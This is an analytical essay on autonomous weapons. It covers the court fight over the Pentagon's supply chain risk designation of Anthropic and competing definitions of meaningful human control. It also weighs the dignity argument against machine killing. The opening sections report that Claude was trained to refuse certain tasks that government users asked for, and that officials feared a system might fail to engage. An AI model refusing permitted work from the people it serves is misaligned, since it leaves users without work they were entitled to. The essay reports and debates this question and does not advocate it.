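Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked most of the measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute in that case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly.

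The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, interpreted a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the statute did not require a bad motive.

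The majority noted that the restrictions had stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas thought the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". He rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

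Some of the evidence was weaker than this suggests. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. An agency that can decline updates faces much less risk from them, but it may not know what a model has learned to refuse until a user asks for it.

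Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She said Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are not much to base a forecast on. The department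 said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

### Who may set the limit

The executive branch bases its case on authority. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, welcomed the appeals court's ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". Voters elect the president, and the law makes officers answer for their orders, but nobody outside Anthropic chose its managers. If a model refuses to help during an attack on a base, the people who wrote the restriction behind the refusal have affected the battle without being responsible for the soldiers. Stop Killer Robots also appeals to the chain of command, but to argue against machines rather than a supplier.

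This argument is strong against a company that can secretly change or switch off a system the military already relies on, but much weaker against one that states a limit in advance. A steelmaker that refuses to make bomb casings does not gain control of the air force, and the government can buy casings elsewhere. The department found another supplier within hours. It could have ended Anthropic's contract without also barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The technology industry association CCIA objected to that wider power in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), saying the ruling left contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

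Anthropic's case depends partly on its knowledge of the model. A developer sees its model fail in many settings and may know better than a general where it is unreliable. If it sells the model for a use it considers unsafe, it may also share the blame for the deaths that follow. But a developer usually knows less about the complete weapon, including its sensors, targets and the ways an enemy may try to deceive it. The directive assigns the testing of all this to the military. Since Anthropic's objection was about reliability, the two sides could in principle have agreed to lift the limit once a weapon passed a test. They would still have had to agree on who ran the test and how many mistakes were acceptable.

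A supplier's limit is also a poor substitute for a public rule. It applies to one company's product only while that company chooses to keep it, and a competitor can profit by accepting fewer restrictions. People who distrust the Pentagon's judgment may be glad that Anthropic refused, but they would have no say if Anthropic's next chief executive changed the policy.

Congress could bind every supplier and every administration, and the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces. It has already stated a policy on human control of nuclear weapons. The main objections are that legislation is slow and that a detailed rule might soon be out of date or stop a crew from defending itself. Congress could partly address these objections by keeping the directive's exemption for defensive weapons and requiring a stricter standard for attacks on people. A Senate bill would require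 the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents, but it would not determine who must choose a target. A law that did would have to specify whether a person must approve each target or only the mission, which the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open.

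## Meaningful human control and what it requires, from 2013

In April 2013, five months after the Pentagon issued its directive, the British organisation Article 36 proposed a stricter standard, "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Governments, lawyers and philosophers have argued ever since about what that requires, and the same weapon can meet one of their definitions but not another.

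### Why states that rejected a ban could use the phrase

Article 36's opportunity came from two statements by the British government in March 2013. A defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". The Foreign Office said that existing law was sufficient and that it had no plans to call for an international ban.

British military doctrine was hard to reconcile with the minister's promise. A 2011 Ministry of Defence note described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

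In a policy paper of April 2013, Article 36 welcomed the government's promise of human control but argued that it meant little until the government explained what control consists of. Someone always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so a government could call almost any weapon controlled. Article 36 set three minimum requirements. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the likely effects and why a particular object was suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. One attack may include several targets, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful if a weapon goes on to further attacks that each need new human consideration.

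A government that opposed a ban could accept the phrase "meaningful human control" because it had already promised human control, and adding "meaningful" did not require it to give up any particular weapon. Article 36 wanted the same phrase to lead to a treaty against weapons that lack such control. Both sides could use it as long as nobody had to say which weapons it ruled out. Article 36 (2015) told members of parliament that the principle appeared consistent with British policy, provided that control meant more than pressing a button when prompted by a computer. Article 36's *UK government* reports that the government later accepted that a working definition of "human control" was part of "an essential first step" for the talks due in 2017.

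The phrase spread quickly. When the CCW held its first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. But UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, noticed that many people were leaving out the words "over individual attacks", so they could mean control over a weapon system, over its selection of targets, or over each attack. An army could claim control over the system by fitting every drone with a working off switch, even if nobody looked at what the drones were attacking.

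### Four attempts at a definition

Paul Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz started from the weapons that armed forces already use. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, imagine a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but without meaningful control. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too far away to see also depends on sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre think he does have control, because he combines the readings with what he knows about the weapon and the situation and judges whether to fire. From cases like these they derive three components:

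- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre left open whether meaningful human control must apply to each attack or at some higher level, such as the rules of engagement.

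Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed a more demanding account with the researcher Heather Roff. In a paper for the CCW's experts that draws on their work, Article 36 (2016) lists four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users. The user needs accurate information about the aim, the technology and the place. A person must judge and act in time, and be able to intervene later. People must be accountable, including those who make and maintain the weapon.

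This account is most useful on area and time. In equally complex surroundings, a weapon that searches a larger area, or searches for longer, is less predictable, so its user has less control. People come and go while it searches, and the commander's aims may change. But a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

Moyes also argues from the law of war, which requires people to judge each attack on a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. If armies stretch the word "attack" from one strike on a gun battery to a day of strikes across a province, a single approval replaces many judgements. Moyes wants a rule to prevent this, but he does not say how large an attack may be.

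In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract theory. Nathan Wood (2026) sets it out and disputes it in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, an article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. The theory has two conditions:

- **Tracking**: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. These include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank.
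- **Tracing**: it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one relevant person with a proper moral understanding of it.

The theory builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. A pilot who would break off her attack if a school bus appeared meets that standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning the law requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them.

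The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini doubted that one formula could suit every weapon. They adapted a scale from Noel Sharkey that runs from the most human control to the least:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
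4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets within limits that people set before launch.

By default, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose the target, with or without a program's suggestions. States could agree on exceptions based on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. In every case, a person must be able to catch the machine's failures, bear criminal responsibility and make the moral decision about life and death. They treat a weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm as a reason to require more control.

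### A radar hunter over 400 square kilometres

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area, looks for a target and destroys itself by crashing into it. Suppose a commander sends one to search a 20-by-20-kilometre area of farmland for two hours. It will attack the first transmitter that matches an enemy air-defence radar, and nobody can call it back. Two hours is realistic, as *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) reports that a selection of loitering munitions for use against people could stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours.

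The commander has trained with the munition and knows its limits. Reconnaissance from that morning shows two mobile radars in the fields, far from any house. Under Horowitz and Scharre's definition, she has meaningful control as long as this information is good enough for her to judge the strike lawful. She would not have it if she had only week-old photographs. The munition's lack of a recall link does not rule out meaningful control, since Horowitz and Scharre accept weapons that nobody can recall after launch.

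Now suppose that after 80 minutes the enemy tows one radar into a schoolyard, and the munition dives at it. On Moyes's account, this went wrong because the commander's information was out of date and she had never judged an attack on that radar in that place. The tracking condition also fails, because she had an excellent reason to hold fire and the munition could not respond to it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would have refused permission before launch, however good her reconnaissance was, because the program selects the target and no person confirms it.

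None of these writers judged this munition, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions. Each row changes the area, duration, setting or target.

| Search | Horowitz and Scharre | Article 36 | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radars, 400 km² of farmland, two hours | Controlled, if the information is good | Probably not | No | No |
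| Radars, 4 km² of farmland, two hours | Controlled, and easier to show | Doubtful without a recall link | No | No |
| Radars, 400 km² of farmland, ten minutes | Controlled, if the information is good | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| One radar just located, 4 km², ten minutes | Controlled | Probably | Depends on the reading of "tracking" | Possibly |
| Warship radars, 400 km² of open sea, two hours | Controlled | More control than over farmland, perhaps enough | Doubtful | Only if a person approves each target |
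| Armed people, 400 km² of farmland, two hours | Almost certainly not | No | No | No |

The definitions agree about armed people, because reconnaissance before launch cannot settle which of them will be lawful targets. They nearly agree about a radar that a drone has just filmed, because launching a weapon to search a small area for ten minutes amounts to deciding to hit that radar. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept limits set in advance if they restrict time and space so tightly that people can reliably trace the choice of target to the operator. The definitions disagree mainly about military objects in places that the commander knows well but cannot watch.

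Tracking is hardest to apply to the short search. If the munition has to respond only to reasons that actually arise, it passes as long as none arise during the ten minutes. If it has to be able to respond to reasons that might have arisen, it fails, but so does a bullet once fired. A defender of the theory can reply that the relevant system is the soldier and his rifle, and that he was responding to reasons until he pulled the trigger. But the commander was also responding to reasons until she launched the munition. The two cases differ in how much can change before impact, which is Moyes's point about area and time.

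Better software would change some of these verdicts. If the munition could recognise a school and break off its attack, Horowitz and Scharre's commander could launch it knowing less about the fields. The munition would also come closer to satisfying the tracking condition, so it would count as being under more human control even though no human was doing anything more. That is an odd result for a theory of human control. It also means that the claim that today's weapons fail to track reasons is a claim about how well they perform.

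Moyes holds, like the ICRC, that the law's duties fall on people, so his legal argument does not depend on what future weapons can do. Amoroso and Tamburrini make both this kind of in-principle argument and one that depends on the technology. They argue that a person is less needed to catch failures as failures become rare, but that a person would still have to decide whether to kill and answer for the death. Horowitz and Scharre had noticed this split in 2015 but did not take a side. Some people wanted meaningful control as a way of making weapons comply with the law, while others would forbid even a weapon that complied.

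Outsiders would find it hard to apply any of these definitions to a real strike. A UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government used a Turkish munition, the Kargu-2, to attack militias without human supervision in March 2020. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out the weapon's missions, but Bode points out that STM had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes. If one setting determines whether a person chose the target, inspectors cannot tell from the wreckage whether anyone was in control.

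### A naval gun and an approved strike

Horowitz and Scharre count an automatic close-in naval gun supervised by a sailor as under meaningful control, because officers decide when to activate it and under what rules. They found that at least 30 countries had supervised defences of this general kind. The gun also does fairly well under Moyes's account, since it covers a small area for a short time. It tracks the crew's main reason for using it, to destroy incoming missiles, but may stop doing so if a friendly aircraft flies into range.

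Amoroso and Tamburrini would permit the gun under an exception for supervised weapons that defend against objects. But until states agreed on that exception, their default rule would forbid a type of weapon that navies have used since the late 1970s. Crews would have a worse defence in the meantime, because a sailor cannot choose each missile as a target in the time available.

A different problem arises when software recommends a strike and a person approves it. Suppose a program identifies a house as an enemy command post, and an officer must accept or reject the strike. She is in the loop, whereas the sailor is only on it. But if she sees only an address and "92 per cent", and always presses "accept", she has no more control than the person with the light bulb. Under Article 36's 2013 requirements, she would need to know why the program suggested this house. And no one can trace the strike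 to a proper moral understanding unless she or someone else has one.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would let her choose from a list of houses but not approve a house that the program proposed alone. Choosing from a list forces her to compare, but that adds little if the program puts one strong candidate beside three that nobody would pick.

Wood draws a sharper contrast with autonomous weapons. A "will-extending" system carries out what its user has decided, while a "will-offloading" system leads the user to hand over the decision. A commander who sends out a weapon she cannot recall must think in advance about its targets, its limits and any bystanders. An officer who defers to a recommendation may think about none of these. Wood concludes that a weapon with nobody in the loop can be under meaningful control while a strike that a person approved is not.

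Wood is right that a person's place in the loop does not settle the matter, but he goes too far in calling this a difference in kind between the two uses. The commander may accept whatever search area and target profile her planning software proposes, and the officer may spend an hour examining the house. He also acknowledges that design and training can make a support tool improve its user's judgement.

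### The complaint about vagueness

Arthur Holland Michel's essay *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026) blames the word "meaningful" for much of the failure to agree on rules. Some people take it to mean that a human must keep a hand on the trigger, while others would count an engineer's work on part of the targeting software as meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre had warned in 2015 that an undefined phrase could seem to resolve the dispute while everyone understood it differently.

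Moyes argued in 2016 that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are just as vague as "meaningful", and that whichever word states choose, they still have to negotiate what it requires. This is a good defence of the phrase as a way to open talks, but a less convincing defence of it as a rule, because an officer has to know before launch whether 400 square kilometres is too much. Drivers' duty of "reasonable care" is also vague, but courts have given it content by deciding thousands of accident cases. Few targeting decisions reach a judge, and armies seldom publish them. The negotiators' newer wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", does not remove this difficulty.

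Holland Michel would replace "meaningful" human control with "mindful" human control. The weapon's user would have to be present, undistracted and aware of her own biases, and after a harmful strike investigators could ask whether she had trusted the software uncritically. He also suggests that, before she approves an attack, the weapon's interface could make her confirm from another source that no civilians are near. This is the most useful idea, because an investigator can check whether she confirmed it.

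But attention cannot replace information, so the commander of the radar hunter may be perfectly mindful at launch and still know nothing about the schoolyard. Holland Michel also writes that it is "impossible to rush a mindful act". If so, a sailor could mindfully decide when to activate the naval gun but could not mindfully approve each shot.

### Too strict or too loose

A strict definition of meaningful human control can rule out weapons that people have long accepted. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed that a commander should be fully aware of the target area, react to any change there and be able to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone from a sling. Wood adds that anti-tank mines and long-range artillery would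 also fail.

Wood calls some versions of meaningful control a "ban in disguise". The description does not fit Human Rights Watch (2016), which argued openly that only a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee control over individual attacks. Wood's criticism of Article 36 is also partly mistaken. He worries that each warhead that strikes might count as a separate attack, but Article 36 had accepted from the beginning that one attack can include several targets.

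Long acceptance of a weapon is weak evidence that people have enough control over it. Armies accepted anti-personnel mines for decades before most states agreed to ban them. Bode argues that operators of air defences often have only seconds to react and may not understand what the system is doing. She links these problems to the shooting down of three airliners, including the one the *Vincennes* destroyed, and to two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. In her view, decades of this practice have led states to treat reduced control as good enough. A definition of meaningful human control that has to allow every weapon in common use will keep that low standard.

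Wood's own account shows the opposite danger. He holds that people can control a weapon through limits they set beforehand, even if nobody watches it afterwards. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, send it out at night, set it to switch off after an hour, and require matching readings from its radar, sound and ground-vibration sensors before it attacks. Each limit rules out some of the things the weapon might hit by mistake. Wood excludes weapons that go on learning in the field, since their users could not rely on such limits.

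These are sensible precautions, and they show that a recall link is not the only form of control. But Wood also says that a user who takes only some of them, knowing that the weapon may still hit a bulldozer, has meaningful control when it does. On this view, even someone who fires blindly into the air controls his gun and merely uses it criminally, so "meaningful" excludes very little. Wood can rightly answer that other rules forbid the reckless attack, since distinction and precautions apply to every weapon. But those older rules would then impose nearly all the limits, and Article 36 proposed the phrase because it thought they were not explicit enough.

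A workable rule probably has to fall between these extremes and set numerical limits for each kind of target. A state might allow a radar hunter to search 4 square kilometres for ten minutes on land and a larger area at sea, and forbid it to attack people. These figures would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but commanders could follow them and investigators could check whether they had.

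### Control without judgement

The word "control" is also a problem. Wood gives the example of a thermostat that keeps his office at 72 degrees Fahrenheit. A colleague whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous is coming to visit, and Wood forgets to turn the heat up. He controls the temperature throughout but fails to think about his guest. In the same way, an operator with an abort key can control a weapon without thinking about the people it could harm.

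Campaigners often use "control" in a broader sense than this. Article 36 defines meaningful human control as "legal decision-making and deliberative moral reasoning" by people for each attack, which mainly describes judgement. Horowitz and Scharre include both judgement, exercised in making an informed decision, and control, which comes from testing and training.

Moyes explains why a rule must require both human control and human judgement. People need some form of control to act on the judgement that the law requires of them, so a lawyer who sees that a target is unlawful but cannot stop the attack protects nobody. Holland Michel describes the opposite failure, a kill switch that its owner never uses. Installing the switch can satisfy a rule that requires only control. To require judgement as well, the rule would have to specify what the person must examine before the attack and how long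 that examination remains valid while the weapon searches for a target.

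## Human dignity as a reason against machine killing, from 2013

Some people object to autonomous weapons even when limits on area, time and type of target stop them from attacking the wrong things. They hold that an army violates a soldier's human dignity if it lets a machine select him to be killed, because even if he is a lawful target, nobody has recognised him as a human being or had the chance to spare him.

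In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell spared an enemy soldier who was within range, running along a trench half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law allowed Orwell to shoot, but he didn't, partly because the trousers made the man look like a fellow creature instead of a Fascist. A weapon that attacked every lawful target it found would have killed the man, and better sensors would have made this more certain.

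*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* urges campaigners to put the dignity objection ahead of the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, because engineers may one day fix that problem. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC used similar language, calling the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

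### The argument and what it needs

The philosopher of technology Peter Asaro gave an early version of this argument in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012). He started from the rights to life and due process. A killing must not be arbitrary, and he thought only human judgement could ensure this. He concluded that states and soldiers have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has determined, in each case, that the force is legitimate.

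In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall. If it was, he wrote, no level of technical competence could justify using them. He wanted a human being to make the decision and bear responsibility for each death, and he called on states to suspend work on such weapons while they agreed on rules.

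Heyns (2017) later wrote of "death by algorithm". The weapon processes the person it targets as a set of sensor readings, and that person has no one to ask for mercy.

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) combined the concern about human dignity with worries about human agency and moral responsibility. It held that how people decide to kill matters as well as the result. It said these concerns together might rule out autonomous weapons that target people.

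These writers differ in detail, but the argument they share has roughly four premises.

1. Even a lawful killing wrongs the victim unless someone recognises that a human life is at stake and could choose to spare it. A defender has to explain why this matters to a soldier who will die either way.
2. A machine cannot recognise a human life in this sense, because it only compares measurements with a stored profile. Greater accuracy would not change that. But the defender must either rule out a future machine that understands what death is, or accept that the objection would not cover it.
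3. The people who built and launched the weapon do not make up for what the machine lacks. The defender needs a reason why a commander's decision to send out a drone falls short when a gunner's decision to fire a shell does not.
4. The wrong is serious enough to justify a ban even if the weapon would save lives. The defender has to weigh an undignified death against additional deaths, or explain why nobody should.

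The best argument for caring how someone reached a decision comes from courts. If a judge convicts a guilty burglar by tossing a coin, the verdict is correct, but the judge has wronged the burglar by ignoring his case. Asaro's appeal to due process relies on a similar idea. The comparison between courts and war is imperfect because nobody holds a hearing before shooting an enemy soldier, and an infantryman who fires at a uniform knows nothing about the man wearing it.

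The claim that dignity outweighs lives is the hardest to defend. If soldiers clearing fighters from a town would kill ten bystanders and machines would kill four, then under a ban six more bystanders would die so that humans, not machines, killed the fighters. A defender can reply that some wrongs are forbidden however much good they would do. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to give his organs to five others. But that patient has a right not to be killed at all, whereas soldiers may kill the fighters anyway, so a machine would deprive the fighters only of a more dignified death. It seems more plausible that dignity is one serious reason against such weapons, and that saving enough lives could outweigh it.

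The dignity argument is stronger outside war. Human Rights Watch's 2014 report *Shaking the Foundations* applied it to policing as well as combat. Police may generally kill only as a last resort to protect life, so an officer facing a man with a knife has to keep looking for another way to end the confrontation. A soldier does not owe an enemy soldier the same consideration.

### Killing for the right reasons

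In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related argument about motives. They imagined a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of an ethnic group he hates. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, yet it seems wrong to send him, because he does not kill for the reasons that justify the killing. A machine does not kill for those reasons either, because it cannot act for reasons at all. They thought this counted against using a machine even if it always chose correctly, though they allowed that other considerations might outweigh the objection.

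Our reaction to the racist's case may come entirely from his hatred, which a machine lacks. A guided missile has no motives either, and people judge the officer who fires it by her motives. The argument Purves and his colleagues make therefore requires a machine that is enough of an agent to need its own reasons for acting but not enough of one to have them. Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap depends on much the same kind of machine.

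Two of these philosophers later tried another explanation. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, grant that critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a person or a machine kills a soldier. They propose that soldiers have an implicit contract with one another, in which each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to human beings, who can understand the value of the life they take. On this view, enemy soldiers have not given a commander permission to attack them with a robot.

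This explains how an army could wrong a soldier it is allowed to kill, and better software would not remove the wrong. But no soldier has actually agreed to this contract, so its terms depend on what soldiers would agree to. A conscript who expects to surrender might rather face a machine that reliably recognises raised hands than a frightened nineteen-year-old. If most soldiers would choose the machine, the contract permits its use.

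In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), the political theorists Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz reject Arkin's view that killing becomes more moral when it is free of emotion. They point out that many of history's worst killings were systematic. Organisers divided the work into routine steps and sorted the victims into categories, so that few participants had to think about a particular death. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons weaken the moral agency of those who kill and encourage armies to place less value on the people they target.

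*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) develops this argument using the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of how routine and dehumanisation remove the restraints on violence. It also raises a concern about "moral deskilling", in which people who seldom make hard judgements become worse at making them.

These are predictions about people, and the historical evidence for them is mixed. In Rwanda in 1994, many of the killers used machetes on neighbours they had known for years. They saw their victims' faces and could have refrained. Renic and Schwarz can answer that a system had already suppressed the killers' restraint, since officials had organised the killing and radio stations had taught listeners to call Tutsi cockroaches. That is fair, but it means that having a human do the killing gives victims little protection once the system around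 him has gone wrong.

Their argument is neither purely about performance nor purely about principle. It could hold even if a machine hit fewer civilians than soldiers do, because an army might still grow careless about whom it sends the machine to kill. But it would fail if officers who used such weapons remained as scrupulous as before. It also applies to a targeting program that gives an officer eighty names to approve in one morning.

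### The vagueness of dignity

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thought that people used the term "human dignity" so broadly that it expressed little more than strong disapproval. He preferred to invoke it only for violations of a few basic entitlements, such as freedom from humiliation and from extreme suffering. In that narrower sense, he saw nothing special about autonomous weapons, because it makes no difference to the people being bombed whether the aircraft has a pilot.

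Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, supported restrictions on autonomous weapons but reached a similar conclusion. She distinguished several meanings of "dignity" and accepted that autonomous weapons violate dignity in some of these senses, but said that other weapons and technologies do too. She advised opponents of autonomous weapons to use the dignity argument only alongside arguments about the law of war and global stability.

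The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds that the violation of dignity would often be invisible. If an army uses piloted and autonomous aircraft together, the family of a dead soldier may never learn which kind killed him. The article also calls dignity a distinctly Western and individualistic concept. It notes that China's written submissions to the GGE included essentially all the objections in an ICRC report except the dignity objection.

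The objection that the violation is invisible is weak against the moral claim, since a man who secretly reads his sister's diary wrongs her even if she never finds out. It is stronger against using dignity as the basis of a treaty, because inspectors would need the weapon's records to find a violation. China's omission shows that the argument did not persuade one important government, or did not suit it, but this is weak evidence about whole cultures.

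The vagueness of "dignity" is a more serious problem because defenders of the argument need the term to distinguish autonomous weapons from other ways of killing. If dignity requires only that an army attack lawful targets and avoid needless suffering, an accurate machine could meet that standard. If it requires that the killer see the victim as a person, much of modern warfare already violates it.

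### Artillery, mines and missiles

A gunner shelling a trench 20 kilometres away has coordinates and never sees the men in it. If dignity required her to recognise each victim as an individual, artillery would violate it, and so would a missile that a planner aims at a barracks of 300 sleeping conscripts. Few supporters of the dignity argument want to ban either weapon.

They can answer that the gunner knows there are people in that trench and decides to kill them. Her decision covers a particular place at a particular time, and she could refuse to fire. The commander who sends an autonomous weapon to search a valley for soldiers does not know whom, if anyone, it will find. The ICRC's emphasis on human agency fits this answer, because it concerns how closely a person's intention is connected to the eventual attack.

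A landmine fails this test more clearly than the weapon in the valley. A soldier buries it in March, and in November it kills whoever steps on it, when no one can decide to spare him. Heyns accepted this and counted it among the reasons for banning landmines. The argument is consistent, but most of the campaign against mines was about the farmers and children they maim. Someone could oppose mines for that reason alone and still accept a weapon that never harmed a farmer or a child.

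The test has an odder result for a drone that an officer sends to find and kill one man without further help, using photographs of his face. The officer has considered this man as an individual and decided that he should die, which is more thought than the gunner gave to anyone in the trench. If recognition is what matters, using the drone may respect dignity better than firing the shell does. A defender could still object that nobody can spare the man if he is carrying his daughter when the drone arrives. That is a good objection, but it applies equally to a long-range missile in its last minutes of flight.

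The philosopher Robert Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect*, where he takes seriously the idea that even enemies at war must stand in some personal relation to each other. He also suggests that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes it no pain, but soldiers understand it as an insult to the dead man. If people widely see machine killing as treating the enemy like vermin, sending the machine expresses contempt whatever the commander feels. This explains why artillery and autonomous weapons could differ even if the victims' experience is the same. But conventions change, and people who grew used to autonomous weapons might stop seeing their use as an insult.

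The comparison therefore narrows the dignity argument, which must depend on whether someone decided on this particular attack and could have held back, not on whether the killer sees the victim. The narrower argument counts strongly against a weapon that searches a province for a week for anyone with a rifle, but much less against one that searches a single trench for ten minutes after an officer has watched armed men enter it.

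### Real soldiers and imagined machines

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) objects that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons compares them with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on his conclusions. Psychological research, he says, shows that bias, negative emotions and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in danger. He wants critics to remember soldiers like those in Arkin's survey who wanted to treat every noncombatant as an insurgent. He expects machines eventually to obey the law of war better than soldiers do.

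This is a strong reply to the claim that machines must break the law because they lack compassion. It answers the dignity argument less directly, because Orwell did not have to be calm or unbiased to spare the man in the trench. But Heller's point does create a difficulty for that argument. If dignity requires that the killer actually recognise the victim's humanity, a soldier who fires out of hatred violates it as much as a machine would. If it requires only that the killer be *able* to recognise it, the hateful soldier's victim received no more than a chance of recognition, which did not help him.

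Someone who defends the dignity argument can accept that a human soldier offers only a chance of holding fire. Similarly, a defendant has a right to a judge who can listen, and that right is worth having even though some judges don't pay attention. The value of the chance depends on how often soldiers do hold their fire. Nobody knows how many have done so, as Orwell did, and armies have little reason to count them.

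Schwarz and Renic (2025) replied to Heller in a symposium on his article, and the title of their paper, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, states their charge against him. The charge is understandable because decades of research have documented the faults Heller finds in soldiers, while his claim that machines will surpass them is partly a forecast. Armies will also choose how to use the machines, and the same frightened or vengeful people may write the target profiles. The symposium's closing article, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), answered the critics and repeated the original complaint in its title.

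Each side can be right that the other relies on an idealised picture. Testing soldiers and weapons side by side could settle much of the dispute about which comply better with the law, but not whether a person who is a lawful target has a claim to a human decision.

### From conscience to law

Machine killing could be wrong and still be legal, so campaigners try to use the Martens clause to connect the moral argument to the law. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. When the delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who fight an occupying army, Martens proposed wording to ensure that gaps in the treaty would not leave people without protection.

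The modern version of the Martens Clause, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, protects civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers. They remain under the protection of established custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". The preamble to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) contains similar words.

1. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.
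2. Where treaties are silent, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people.
3. Letting a machine decide to kill a person offends against both.
4. Armies therefore may not do it, even without a new treaty.

Lawyers disagree most about how much legal force the clause has by itself. On a narrow reading, it only restates that customary law still applies and that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty mentions it. On a middle reading, courts should use humanity and conscience to interpret unclear rules. The argument above depends on the broadest reading, on which conscience can forbid a weapon that neither treaty nor custom forbids.

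In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the Martens Clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But the judges did not hold that the clause outlawed nuclear weapons in all circumstances, and those weapons would be a likely candidate if public conscience alone could ban a weapon. The clause is more convincing as a reason for states to write a new rule than as proof that one already exists.

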